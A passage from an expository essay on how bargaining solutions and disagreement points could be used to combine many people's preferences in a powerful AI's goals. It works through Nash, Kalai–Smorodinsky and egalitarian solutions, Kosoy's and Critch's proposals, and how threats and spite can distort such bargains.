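Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had to stipulate a disagreement point because a person's moral theories don't literally bargain, so there isn't obviously any fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They aim to choose a point that makes the whole theory give satisfactory advice. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, this leaves the point as a free variable, constrained only by its results. An AI's designer could likewise use easy cases to choose the point, then apply it to hard ones. This would help only if people agreed about enough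 of the easy cases.

Besides the random dictator, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the "anti-utopia" point, which gives each party its lowest utility among the available options. For Ana and Ben, that is again (0, 0). This point is easy to compute, but the result can depend on options nobody would choose.

One of their examples shows the risk. Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether to count only humans or all sentient animals. The four applications score as follows.

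| Application | If all sentient animals count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah finds both views equally likely. Without the rat experiment, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0), and the Nash solution funds the disease project, with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. Including the experiment lowers the point to (−50, 0). The disease project's product is then 65 × 9 = 585, but cash wins the grant with 60 × 10 = 600. The rat experiment would never win, yet including it changes the winner to one that is worse according to the view most opposed to the experiment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest utilities on the Pareto frontier only, which removes the effect of the rat experiment.

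A badly placed disagreement point can also let a tiny minority win. Suppose someone has 99% confidence in one theory and 1% in another, and the two theories conflict over a single choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash solution that raises each theory's gain over the disagreement point to the power of that theory's probability. Their formula implies that the 1% theory can win outright if disagreement is catastrophic according to the other theory. If disagreement is no worse for the 1% theory than losing the choice, the 1% theory wins once the gap between disagreement and losing is, for the 99% theory, more than 99 times the gap between losing and winning. The same arithmetic applies to 99 people who dread disagreement and one who doesn't mind it. This is a worry for Kosoy's disagreement point, since some people fear extinction much more than others.

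Their remaining suggestion is to take the disagreement point from outside the list of utilities, for instance by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. This avoids the trouble with the rat experiment, but the point is then only as neutral as doing nothing would be, and an AI that controls a power grid and a hospital could kill people by doing nothing.

### Leaving people alone

Critch starts from the requirement that the disagreement point stay fixed. A person can only have a fixed fallback if something protects it from the negotiation. For many people, that fallback is their home. Norms against threats and trespass let them say "no" and go home, and what they have there doesn't depend on how the talks went.

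Critch generalises this to boundaries, meaning whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. To find someone's fallback, we would first look for a physical boundary strong enough to protect them, and if there is none, for a social convention that does. Failing that, we would ask whether the parties would have agreed, behind a veil of ignorance, to respect each other's boundaries. Critch presents this as a research idea and does not give a formula.

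This candidate deals best with threats. If Ben's disagreement utility is what he would have if nobody crossed his boundaries, Ana can't lower it by threatening to burn down his house. It also avoids the cruelty of the maximin payoff, since being left alone is much better for Ben than having eight billion people act against him.

No physical boundary would stop a superhuman AI, however, so the designers would have to rely on conventions or on an imagined agreement. They would also need to know what lies inside each person's boundary. If Ana and Ben own none of the resources the AI controls, leaving them alone gives (0, 0). If they own half each, it gives (0.5, 0.707), and there is nothing to bargain over. The idea of a boundary doesn't settle which is right. Critch observes that wars are largely about crossing or redrawing boundaries, so people may disagree about boundaries as much as about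 anything else.

Some people also can't survive without other people's care. A baby or a patient on dialysis would have a very low disagreement utility even if nobody crossed their boundaries. To raise it, the designers would have to count a claim to care as part of what a person has without an agreement. That goes well beyond protecting homes and bodies, and even beyond the philosopher David Gauthier's moral baseline, which only rules out gaining by making others worse off.

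### The world that building the AI has already changed

Cancelling the launch once the AI is ready would not bring back the world as it would have been without the AI. By then, the project has bought chips and electricity, hired researchers away from other work, and perhaps pushed rival projects to hurry. These lasting effects complicate the simplest promise to make to people, which is that nobody will end up worse off than they would have been without the AI.

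"Without the AI" could therefore mean that the AI exists but nobody turns it on, or that nobody ever started the project. In the second case, the AI would have to work out how each of eight billion people would have fared over years of history that never happened, and nobody could check its answer. Some of those people would never have been born, such as a child whose parents met while working on the project.

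Mohseni avoids this difficulty for the AI side of his bargain. He sets the AI's baseline at what it would produce with all the resources and no human contribution, regardless of who built it. He calls this "a counterfactual on production", not one about the AI's origin. The human baseline is the payoff before AI. Designers could do something similar for individuals by recording how well off everyone was on the day before the project began, which would at least be a matter of fact. But a snapshot ignores everything that would have changed without the project. Someone who was ill that day might have recovered within a month, yet their disagreement utility would permanently reflect the illness.

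The choice between the two meanings also affects what counts as a benefit. Suppose Ana and Ben each had a utility of 0.4 before the project began. Building the AI used up so much that each would have only 0.1 if somebody cancelled the launch now. If we measure from 0.1, the first 0.3 that the AI gives each of them counts as a gain, although it only replaces what the project took. The Nash solution hardly changes, with x = 0.64 if we measure from the earlier world and x = 0.66 if we measure from a cancelled launch, because both lost the same amount. If the project had harmed only Ben, he would lose again in the bargain, because measuring from a cancelled launch would weaken his position.

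## Who gains and who loses when the disagreement point changes?

Suppose Ana can run a small version of project A on her own that is worth 0.4 to her. The disagreement point then moves from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0). If instead only Ben has a fallback, worth 0.6 to him, the disagreement point moves to (0, 0.6). In both cases, their preferences and the outcomes the AI could bring about stay the same. The table gives the share x of the AI's resources that goes to Ana's project.

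| Rule | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Equal sum, with nobody below their disagreement utility | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Sum rescaled from the disagreement point | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.342 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.771 | 0.340 |

The equal sum selects the same outcome whatever the disagreement point. In the last column, it leaves Ben with 0.5, which is worse than the 0.6 he would have without the AI. Adding a floor raises Ben only to 0.6, so he gains nothing from the AI, while Ana goes from 0 to 0.64.

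The other three rules all respond to Ana's fallback in the same way. Once she has 0.4, she and Ben are in effect dividing the remaining 60% of the resources, and that smaller problem has the same shape as the original one. Each rule gives her 0.4 plus her old share of the rest. Under Nash, that is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.8. More generally, if Ana's disagreement utility is a and Ben's is 0, the Nash solution is

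x = (2 + a) / 3

so she keeps a third of any improvement in her fallback. Ben pays for it. His utility falls from 0.577 to 0.447, although nothing about him has changed.

Ben's fallback has a larger effect. Under the Nash solution, it cuts Ana's share roughly in half and raises Ben's utility from 0.577 to 0.811. Some increase was unavoidable, because Ben could now get more than 0.577 without a deal, but 0.811 is far more than his fallback gives him.

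The rescaled sum is Peitler's rule, which counts each person's gain as a fraction of their largest possible gain. When the disagreement point moves to (0, 0.6), Ben's largest possible gain shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so each unit of his utility counts 2.5 times as much as before. Ana's shrinks only to 0.64, so each unit of hers counts about 1.6 times as much. Ben's weight therefore rises to 1.6 times Ana's, and her share drops by 0.39, more than under either bargaining solution. An AI that maximizes a sum is indifferent to people's fallbacks only if the sum's weights don't depend on the disagreement point.

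### Extinction risk as an input

If the disagreement point is a forecast, it has to include the chance p that some other AI would kill everyone. If Ana would otherwise keep her 0.4, her disagreement utility is 0.4(1 − p), and the Nash solution becomes

x = (2 + 0.4(1 − p)) / 3

An estimate of AI risk is now a term in the formula that divides the resources. The next table shows Ana's share under the Nash solution when only she has a fallback, when only Ben has one, and when both do.

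| Chance of extinction without a deal | Only Ana would keep 0.4 | Only Ben would keep 0.6 | Both would keep theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.342 | 0.524 |
| 10% | 0.787 | 0.384 | 0.543 |
| 50% | 0.733 | 0.529 | 0.608 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.643 | 0.657 |
| 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The bottom row uses Kosoy's disagreement point, which gives no weight to past advantages. In the rows above it, the AI's forecast matters a good deal. When only Ben has a fallback, raising the AI's estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 50% increases Ana's share from 0.384 to 0.529, even though both people's preferences and the AI's abilities stay the same.

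The last column shows, oddly, that Ana's share can fall when her disagreement utility rises. Suppose other AI projects become safer, so that the chance of extinction falls from 50% to 10%. That is good for both people, and Ana's disagreement utility rises from 0.2 to 0.36. But her share falls from 0.608 to 0.543, because Ben's position improves by more than hers.

People who disagree with the AI's forecast may also think the bargain is unfair to them. Suppose only Ben has a fallback, he is certain there is no risk, and the AI puts the risk at 90%. The AI gives him 0.598. He believes he would have had 0.6 without the AI, so he thinks it has made him slightly worse off. The AI estimates that he would have had 0.06, which means it has raised his expected utility about tenfold.

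Some changes in the forecast don't affect the Nash solution. Suppose a failed bargain isn't final, and there is a 50% chance that everyone would still end up with the Nash outcome and a 50% chance that neither project gets anything. The disagreement point then lies halfway between (0, 0) and (0.667, 0.577), at (0.333, 0.289). Solving the problem again from there still gives x = 0.667. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* uses this property as the main axiom to derive the Nash solution without the much-criticised independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks this property. If we move the disagreement point halfway from (0, 0) to (0.618, 0.618), Ana's share rises from 0.618 to 0.640.

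Under Nash, a better forecast for the disagreement point does not change the outcome if everyone's prospects improve in proportion to what they stood to gain. News that favours some people over others does change it. Extinction risk usually changes the outcome because the people with the most comfortable lives have the most to lose.

### Gaining from someone else's fallback

With only two people on the frontier, any gain for Ana comes at Ben's expense. In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), William Thomson studied what happens when one person's disagreement utility rises and everything else stays the same. Under both bargaining solutions, that person never ends up worse off, but in groups of three or more, somebody else may gain too.

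For example, Dan enjoys project A as much as Ana does, and both can use it at once, so each has a utility of x, while Ben has √(1 − x). If everyone's disagreement utility is 0, the Nash solution maximises x²√(1 − x), which gives x = 0.8. If Ana's disagreement utility then rises to 0.4, x rises to 0.852. Dan gains as much as Ana, although his own disagreement utility is still 0, and Ben's utility falls from 0.447 to 0.384.

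Dan can gain even when his own fallback gets worse. Suppose he starts with a disagreement utility of 0.1, which makes x 0.811. If his disagreement utility then falls to 0 while Ana's rises from 0 to 0.4, x rises to 0.852 and Dan is better off than before. Economists call this the transfer paradox. In a world of eight billion people, if those with the best fallbacks happen to love opera, the AI might build more opera houses, which would also benefit opera lovers with no fallback and leave football fans worse off.

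Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, separates two requirements that his earlier paper had combined. When a person's disagreement utility rises, the self-regarding requirement is that this person doesn't lose, and the other-regarding requirement is that nobody else gains. Both solutions meet the first. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* derives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from how it responds to changes in the disagreement point, whereas Kalai and Smorodinsky relied on how it responds to a larger feasible set. The other-regarding requirement fails in Dan's case.

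The egalitarian solution meets both. It gives everyone the same gain in utility over their disagreement point, and makes that gain as large as possible. With no fallbacks, Ana, Dan and Ben all get 0.618. When Ana's fallback rises to 0.4, she gets 0.822, and Dan and Ben get 0.422 each. Dan and Ben each lose 0.196, and only Ana gains.

Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, proves that with three or more people, only the egalitarian solution meets a certain set of conditions. If one person's disagreement utility rises and another's falls, the first person must not lose, the second must not gain, and no bystander may gain more than the first or lose more than the second. The solution must also leave nobody below their disagreement utility, no available outcome may be better for everyone than the chosen one, and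 small changes in the problem must never make the outcome jump.

But Dan drops to 0.422 only because the AI spoils about half of his enjoyment of project A, the same kind of waste as in Cleo's case. Ben gets 0.422, up from 0.384 under Nash, because Ana's project gets a smaller share.

The egalitarian solution also needs a common unit of utility, which the two bargaining solutions were designed to avoid. If we write Ben's utility as 2√(1 − x), equalizing gains from (0, 0) gives Ana a share of 0.828 instead of 0.618. Bossert accepts the need for a common unit, arguing that arbitrators compare people's gains and losses all the time. That may be true of arbitrators who know the people involved and share their customs, but not of an AI that has only their utility functions.

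*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses a milder requirement, that everyone else lose whenever one person's disagreement utility rises. Among other axioms, it adds the property mentioned above, that moving the disagreement point towards the solution leaves the solution unchanged. Only the weighted egalitarian solutions, which keep people's gains in fixed proportions, satisfy all the axioms. Those proportions are exchange rates between people's utilities, so the weights still have to be set. An AI without an agreed exchange rate should probably let Dan have his windfall.

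### A moral parliament that rarely bargained

So far all of these effects come from small invented cases. The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran into them while building its *Moral Parliament Tool*, software for donors who aren't sure which moral view is right. Users fill a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, such as Kantianism or several kinds of utilitarianism, in proportion to their confidence in each. The tool scores 19 hypothetical charitable projects according to each worldview, and users then pick a rule, such as Nash bargaining. Arvo Muñoz Morán and Derek Shiller developed the tool (Rethink Priorities, *Navigating bioethical disagreements*).

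Under the Nash option, each worldview starts with a share of the budget that it can spend as it likes. This is the equal-shares disagreement point again, adjusted for confidence in each worldview. Rethink Priorities tried it on a parliament loosely modelled on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, with nine projects to choose from. Maximising the average score across worldviews sent the money to shrimp welfare and AI projects, while Nash bargaining spread it much more widely. An option called Moral Marketplace, in which the worldviews spend their shares without bargaining, produced a very similar budget to Nash bargaining. The variety therefore seems to have come from the starting shares, with little added by multiplying the gains.

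One of the people involved later said that the results of Nash bargaining were very sensitive to the disagreement point, and that true bargains could be pretty rare under plausible disagreement points. For most worldviews, there was a project that fit well, and spending their own share on it was better by their standards than any compromise on offer.

Suppose two worldviews each have half of the money, and neither values the other's favourite project. A shared project is better for both only if each thinks that a dollar spent on it does more than half as much good as a dollar spent on its own favourite. Few projects meet that threshold. With ten worldviews, the threshold falls to a tenth, and with eight billion people it is close to zero. An AI serving all of humanity might therefore find many more bargains than a parliament with a handful of worldviews, provided that nearly everyone values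 some of the same things at least a little.

The team's other candidate for the disagreement point was a neutral zero, if one could be defined. This did produce compromises, but by the standards of many of the worldviews, they were worse than getting back their own share of the budget.

An example from the same discussion has two options, A and B, and two worldviews. Suffering everywhere matters under the first worldview, and only what happens nearby matters under the second. The gains below are for the first worldview, then the second.

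| Option | Gains over the status quo | Product | Gains over the worst outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 10 | 20 | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 |
| B | 4 and 6 | 24 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

B wins when gains are measured from the status quo, but A wins easily when they are measured from the worst possible outcome. The worst outcome involves immense suffering in distant places, so avoiding it is worth 10,000 to the first worldview. Choosing B over A adds another 2, which raises that worldview's gain by 0.02%, while choosing A over B raises the second worldview's gain by half. Measuring from the worst outcome therefore gives the worldview most averse to that outcome almost no influence on the choice between A and B.

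A number much smaller than 10,000 would also reverse the result. The worst outcome is 2 worse than the status quo for the second worldview. If it were also 2 worse for the first, the options would tie, with products of 4 × 12 and 6 × 8, both 48. If it were any worse than that for the first worldview, A would win. Two designers who both wanted a neutral baseline could easily choose baselines that favor different options.

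A bad disagreement point is awkward for anyone who values bargaining as insurance. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, supports giving everyone's moral views a say in a world with very capable AI, partly as a hedge against a wrong moral theory controlling everything. John also wants to capture at least some of the value if some outcomes are astronomically better than others. But people who believe the stakes are that high may also think it astronomically important to avoid the disagreement point. If the default is bad enough by their standards, they give up most of their influence over everything else in exchange for protection from catastrophe.

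### Does abundance make the disagreement point unimportant?

In all these examples, the gains from agreeing are of roughly the same size as the differences between people's fallbacks. A superhuman AI might create far more wealth than that. Take two people with logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of their resources is worth the same to them. Without the AI, the first has 10 units and the second has 1. With it, they have 22 units to divide. If the first gets y, the Nash solution maximises

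(ln y − ln 10) × ln(22 − y)

and the answer is about 16.8 units for the first person and 5.2 for the second. The first person's head start matters a lot. Now let the total grow while the fallbacks stay at 10 and 1.

| Total units | First person's units | First person's share |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 16.8 | 76% |
| 220 | 138 | 63% |
| 11,000 | 6,250 | 57% |
| 11 million | 5.9 million | 54% |
| 11 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 52% |

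Having ten times as much as someone else is a lead of about 3.3 doublings. With 22 units to share, the deal gives the first person less than one doubling and the second about 2.4, so the lead is larger than either gain. With 11 million units, they gain about 19 and 22 doublings, so the lead matters little. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution behaves similarly, giving the first person 53% of the 11 million.

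The convergence is slow, though. Multiplying the total by a million, from 11 million to 11 trillion, moves the split by only two percentage points. The absolute gap also keeps growing, from 9 units before the deal to more than 800,000 when they share 11 million. This counts as near-equality only if one accepts, as logarithmic utility assumes, that a person with 5.9 million is hardly better off than one with 5.1 million.

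Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that abundance eases conflict. The same figures support this. If the second person could reject the deal and fight for everything, losing would leave them with their original one unit. With 22 units at stake, fighting is worth it only if their chance of winning is above 54%. With 11 million, the chance must be above 95%, because half of that amount is already so good that hardly any odds justify risking it for the other half.

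Abundance makes the disagreement point less important only if most of the wealth depends on reaching an agreement. If the two people would each own a rival AI without the deal, their fallbacks might be 5 million and 500,000 out of a possible 11 million. These are the same proportions as 10 and 1 out of 22, so the first person again gets 76%, however large the amounts become. The forecast therefore matters again, because the split depends on whether people would become rich without a deal.

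The people also have to care less and less about each additional unit. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may think that twice the resources are twice as good, without limit. If both people have such linear preferences, the Nash solution gives each their fallback plus half of the surplus. With 22 units, they get 15.5 and 6.5. With 11 million, their shares still differ by only 9 units, so the disagreement point's influence shrinks even faster than it did with logarithmic utility. But the second person would still be tempted to fight, and would risk everything for any chance of winning above about 50%, because winning would double what they have.

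Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes how abundance could bring out disagreements that scarcity had hidden. At present, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can agree on curing diseases and ending poverty. Once an AI has done both, they run out of shared projects. The first may want to fill the future with minds that feel uniform bliss and want almost nothing, and the second may see little value in such lives. If only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by either standard, most of what each cares about is still in dispute after the easy agreements. A logarithmic curve, on which the first few doublings bring much of the benefit, would then describe their preferences badly.

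Abundance changes nothing for people who care mainly about having more than others. Suppose the two people with 10 units and 1 unit care only about their share of the total. Without the deal, the first has 10/11 and the second has 1/11. Those shares already add up to the whole, so the disagreement point is on the frontier and there is nothing to bargain over. The first person gets 10 of every 11 units however much the AI produces.

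## Can one person block the bargain, or profit from threats and lies?

Hugo wants nobody to exist, himself included, so his utility is minus the number of people alive. Everyone else gets 1 from existing and 0 from not existing. Kosoy rejected an empty world as the disagreement point because of people like Hugo. With that disagreement point, everyone would start from 0, which is the most Hugo can get, so both bargaining solutions would select the empty world even if eight billion people wanted to live.

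The equal sum of utilities on scales from 0 to 1 overrides Hugo's preference. His utility is 0 in a world with all n + 1 people and 1 in the empty world, so each person who exists lowers it by 1/(n + 1). That person gains 1 by existing, so the AI lets all the others live.

Sums that use other scales can be less safe. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, looks at the variance rescaling that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defended, which gives everyone's ratings the same variance. Suppose the AI has N options, and one person rates a single option 1 and the rest 0. Those ratings hardly vary, so rescaling them to a variance of 1 puts the favourite about √N above the other options. For someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is only 2. With more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, the first person outvotes eight billion people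 of the second kind. An AI that can rearrange the world has far more options than that.

Under the bargaining solutions, choosing a different world as the disagreement point doesn't remove Hugo's veto, because adding a person to any world hurts Hugo and removing one hurts that person. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* claims more broadly that among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make somebody worse off. This holds if even one person's preferences are exactly opposed to everyone else's.

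Kosoy considered leaving such people out of the bargain. But Hugo and the people who want to live block each other, so removing either side would restore agreement, and a rule of removing whoever prevents a bargain gives no basis for choosing between them. Hugo also need not be confused or cruel, since someone might conclude after careful thought that an empty world is better because it contains no suffering.

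### A disagreement point built from smaller groups

Kosoy's main proposal keeps Hugo in the bargain but takes away his veto. The AI solves the problem recursively, using the results for small groups to solve it for larger ones. For one person, the AI does whatever that person likes best. For a larger group, it imagines the world without each member in turn and finds the best outcome for those who remain. Each person's disagreement utility is the worst they get in any of these outcomes, including the one in which they are missing. The AI then applies the Nash solution, using these utilities as the disagreement point.

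Suppose there are only two people, Hugo and Ida. In a world without Hugo, Ida lives, so she gets 1 and Hugo's utility is −1. In a world without Ida, Hugo chooses that nobody exists, and both get 0. The worst results are therefore 0 for Ida and −1 for Hugo. If Ida lives with probability p, she gains p and Hugo gains 1 − p relative to these. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, so the AI gives Ida a 50% chance of living.

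A third person, Jon, also wants to live. When one of the three is missing, the best outcomes for the other two are as follows.

| Missing person | Ida's utility | Jon's utility | Hugo's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Jon | ½ | 0 | −½ |
| Ida | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Worst result | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If Ida and Jon each live with probability p, the product of the three gains is p × p × (2 − 2p), which is largest at p = ⅔. With n people who want to live, each survives with probability n/(n + 1).

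The bottom row doesn't describe any possible world, because Ida and Jon are both missing from it, yet Hugo's utility is as low as if both were alive. This leaves room for a bargain. It also explains why Kosoy takes the worst result over all the smaller groups, instead of only the one that leaves out the person in question. Everyone gets at least their disagreement utility in every world in the table, so the AI can always find an outcome that is no worse than the disagreement point for anybody.

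If eight billion people want to live and each has an n/(n + 1) chance of living, each faces a risk of about one in eight billion, and the expected number of deaths is just under one. That is far better than an empty world, but the equal sum would have protected all eight billion, and many people would say that Hugo's wish deserves no concession at all. The solution also fixes only each person's chance of living, so the AI could either kill one person at random or run a one-in-eight-billion risk of killing everyone. Hugo and the others value these two lotteries equally, although most real people would not.

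People do better when they care about one another. If Ida and Jon each want as many of them as possible to live, an average of 1.5 of them live under the same procedure, compared with 1.33 if each cares only about their own life.

A larger number of Hugos causes much more trouble. If there are two, each one's disagreement utility comes from a world in which a single Hugo has already won his concession. They start bargaining from there and win a further one. With k Hugos, everyone else's chance of living is

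n/(n + 1) × n/(n + 2) × … × n/(n + k)

For eight billion people and 100,000 Hugos, this is about 54%, so one Hugo in every 80,000 people would nearly halve everybody's chance of survival. Kosoy's proposal therefore handles a lone outlier well but not a small movement.

The definition also asks the AI to evaluate worlds from which it has removed people. One reply to Kosoy called this horrific if applied to real people. Kosoy answered that the AI only considers such worlds, and would choose one only if enough people wanted it strongly enough. Another version keeps everyone in the world but ignores one person's preferences. That person's disagreement utility can then be worse than death, because some of the others may want to hurt them.

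### Ignoring what people want for others' lives

Hugo's preferences cause trouble because they are about other people. Kosoy also proposed a two-stage procedure that at first sets such preferences aside, using an operation called denosing (after "nosy" preferences).

Suppose a person's utility depends on their own experiences, the other parties' experiences, and facts that nobody observes directly. To denose it, the AI pretends that the other parties' experiences are always whatever this person would most like them to be. The denosed utility then depends only on the person's own experiences and the unobserved facts. The AI first computes a bargain using the denosed utilities, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. It then scores the result with each person's real utility function. Those scores become the disagreement point for a second bargain, which uses the real utilities.

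For example, two people each get a world of their own, and each world contains something the other finds repellent. Keeping it adds 0.1 to its owner's utility and takes 0.3 from the other person's. In the first stage neither objects to the other's world, so both things stay. If each person would have a utility of 1 without the other's repellent thing, each now has 0.7. In the second stage they agree to remove both things, and each rises to 0.9. If the two amounts were swapped, both things would stay. Kosoy wanted to protect private life in this way because a majority might, for example, be disgusted by gay sex and want an AI to prevent it everywhere.

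Denosing also deals with Hugo. His wish that others not exist has no effect on the first bargain, so all of them live. In the second bargain, he could do better only if somebody agreed to die, and he has nothing to offer in return. Denosing therefore gives him no chance of taking someone's life, whereas the recursive definition gives him a small one.

Ordinary denosing preserves concern for animals and future people, since they aren't parties to the bargain. For outliers, Kosoy suggested a stronger version that also ignores their preferences about facts they can't observe. One respondent asked who should get this treatment. If everyone did, nobody's preferences would determine the facts that no one can observe. If the AI applied it to people who seem too willing to let everyone die, it might ignore the concerns of altruists who fear that the future will contain terrible suffering.

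Embedded copies raise a harder objection. Suppose Ben wants to experience in full detail what it is like for Ana to suffer. Reproducing that experience may require a copy of Ana inside his mind. If Ben controls his own experiences, the copy suffers, and the second bargain starts from a world where this has already happened. Ana will be horrified but can't stop it unless he agrees. If the copy instead counts as Ana, she controls part of what Ben experiences, and he may hate the result.

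Kosoy hoped that a better version could ban the running of other people's minds, so that almost any experience would satisfy Ben's wish. That version depends on a theory of which computations are taking place in the physical world, and the theory has an unsolved problem. The reply added that Ben might get around the ban by describing Ana indirectly. Denosing is probably the best of these remedies for ordinary nosiness, but it doesn't yet define the boundary between one person's life and another's if minds can contain copies of other minds.

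### A bonus for wanting to do harm

A random dictatorship gives people no reason to lie about their favourite outcome, because each person's answer matters only if the AI picks that person. But using it as the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, rewards people who would use their turn to hurt others. Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found this flaw in a later form of Yudkowsky's proposal, in which delegates for each person negotiate as though a randomly chosen person would decide if they failed to agree.

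Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and gave an example. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the remaining 99% all want the same heaven, a random dictator gives each of them

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would rather hand over every resource than take that risk, so the 1% could "steal the entire future".

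How much the 1% get depends on the bargaining solution. Suppose 99 people want heaven and one spiteful person values hell slightly more than having all the resources for a harmless project. Without the desire to create hell, this person would get 1% of the resources under either solution. With it, they get about 2% under the Nash solution, because each of the other 99 people contributes a factor to the product it maximizes. They get about 51% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which doesn't depend on how many people want the same thing. The spiteful person would get everything under Nash only if hell were about 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good. Yudkowsky's example therefore describes the most that the 1% could demand, and they would get far less under the Nash solution.

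Even so, under both solutions the spiteful person gains by wanting something worse for others. People who replied to Cederborg suggested excluding fanatics, or thought true fanatics would be too rare to matter. Cederborg answered that the largest bonus would still go to the remaining person most determined to do harm. The proposed remedy is to give each person real influence over the AI's goals for that person, which is close to the first stage of denosing.

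### Threats that nobody carries out

People who aren't spiteful may still threaten harm to get a better deal. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's bargaining theory to such cases. Each person first chooses a threat, which is what they would do if the talks failed, and the two threats fix the disagreement point. The Nash solution then determines the agreement. Since both people know this, each picks the threat that will lead to the best agreement for them.

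Suppose Ana would have 0.4 without an agreement and Ben would have nothing, so that she gets x = 0.80. If Ben can commit to destroying her fallback, the disagreement point drops to (0, 0) and her share to 0.667. Ben's utility rises from 0.447 to 0.577, and he never has to destroy anything. He would still gain from the threat if carrying it out would hurt him too, as long as it would leave him above −0.447.

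In the next example, Ben also has a fallback of 0.6, and he and Ana can each threaten to destroy the other's fallback. The table shows Ana's utility, then Ben's.

| | Ben makes no threat | Ben makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes no threat | 0.524, 0.690 | 0.342, 0.811 |
| Ana makes a threat | 0.800, 0.447 | 0.667, 0.577 |

Each does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten. Ana gains from this and Ben loses. He ends up with 0.577, less than the 0.6 he could have had if they had never met.

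A threat works only if the other side believes it. If Ana refuses to give in, Ben has no reason to carry out a threat that hurts him too. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two people deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. An AI could make threats matter even without any talks if it predicts what everyone would do without an agreement and uses that as the starting point for the bargain. People who expect its launch would then have a reason to prepare ways of hurting each other beforehand.

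One defence is to treat each person's fallback as a limit on the agreement, as Vohra and Ray do for coalitions, instead of subtracting it from their utility. If we treat Ana's 0.4 this way and measure gains from (0, 0), the Nash solution gives her 0.667 with or without the fallback, and Ben gains nothing by destroying it. But Ana also loses the advantage her fallback gave her when nobody was making threats. The designers must still decide that (0, 0) is the right starting point and that no threat can lower it.

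### What a harmful button is worth

The theory of threats becomes much simpler when people can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any such two-person game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each person receives half of their combined payoff, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, one receives half of the difference between their payoffs and the other loses the same amount. Each person's coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive") is the sum of what they would get from playing each part well.

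Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Their combined profit is largest, at $680, when the first vendor goes to the beach and the second to the airport, so the cooperative part is worth $340 to each. In the competitive part both choose the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. Half the difference, $100, is added to the first vendor's $340 and subtracted from the second's, which gives coco values of $440 and $240. To reach these values, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to the second, who earns another $80 at the airport.

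Kalai and Kalai (2013) showed in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that all the major solutions with variable threats agree on this answer for two people who can make such payments. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a formula and axioms for any number of players.

This seems reasonable for hot dogs, but the coco value also pays people for inventing ways to hurt each other. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that if you acquire an option you don't care about, but someone else would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it.

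Suppose Bob can stay quiet, which leaves him and his neighbour Alice at $0 each, or play loud music, which is worth $10 to him and costs her $100. He could also build a button that does $1,000 of damage to Alice and brings him nothing. Staying quiet has the largest combined payoff, so Bob stays quiet under all three rules in the table, but the rules differ in how much Alice pays him for it.

| Rule | Payment without the button | Payment with the button |
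|---|---|---|
| Coco value | $55 | $500 |
| Even split from what Bob would really do | $55 | $55 |
| ROSE value | $10 | $10 |

The middle row follows Diffractor's suggestion that each person's fallback should be what they would choose if the talks broke down. Bob would play music, not press the button. Moving from music to quiet saves $90 in total, and splitting that evenly gives Bob $55, which is the $10 he gets from music plus $45. However, the rule is sensitive to small changes in preferences. If Bob came to value pressing the button at $11, it would replace music as his fallback, and Alice would owe him $505.50. One commenter noted that people would then have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining.

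Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. One person moves first and takes as much as possible, leaving the other just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The ROSE value averages the results over both orders. In the music game, both orders give Bob the $10 he could have had by playing music. If he got $11 worth of enjoyment from the button, he would get $11.

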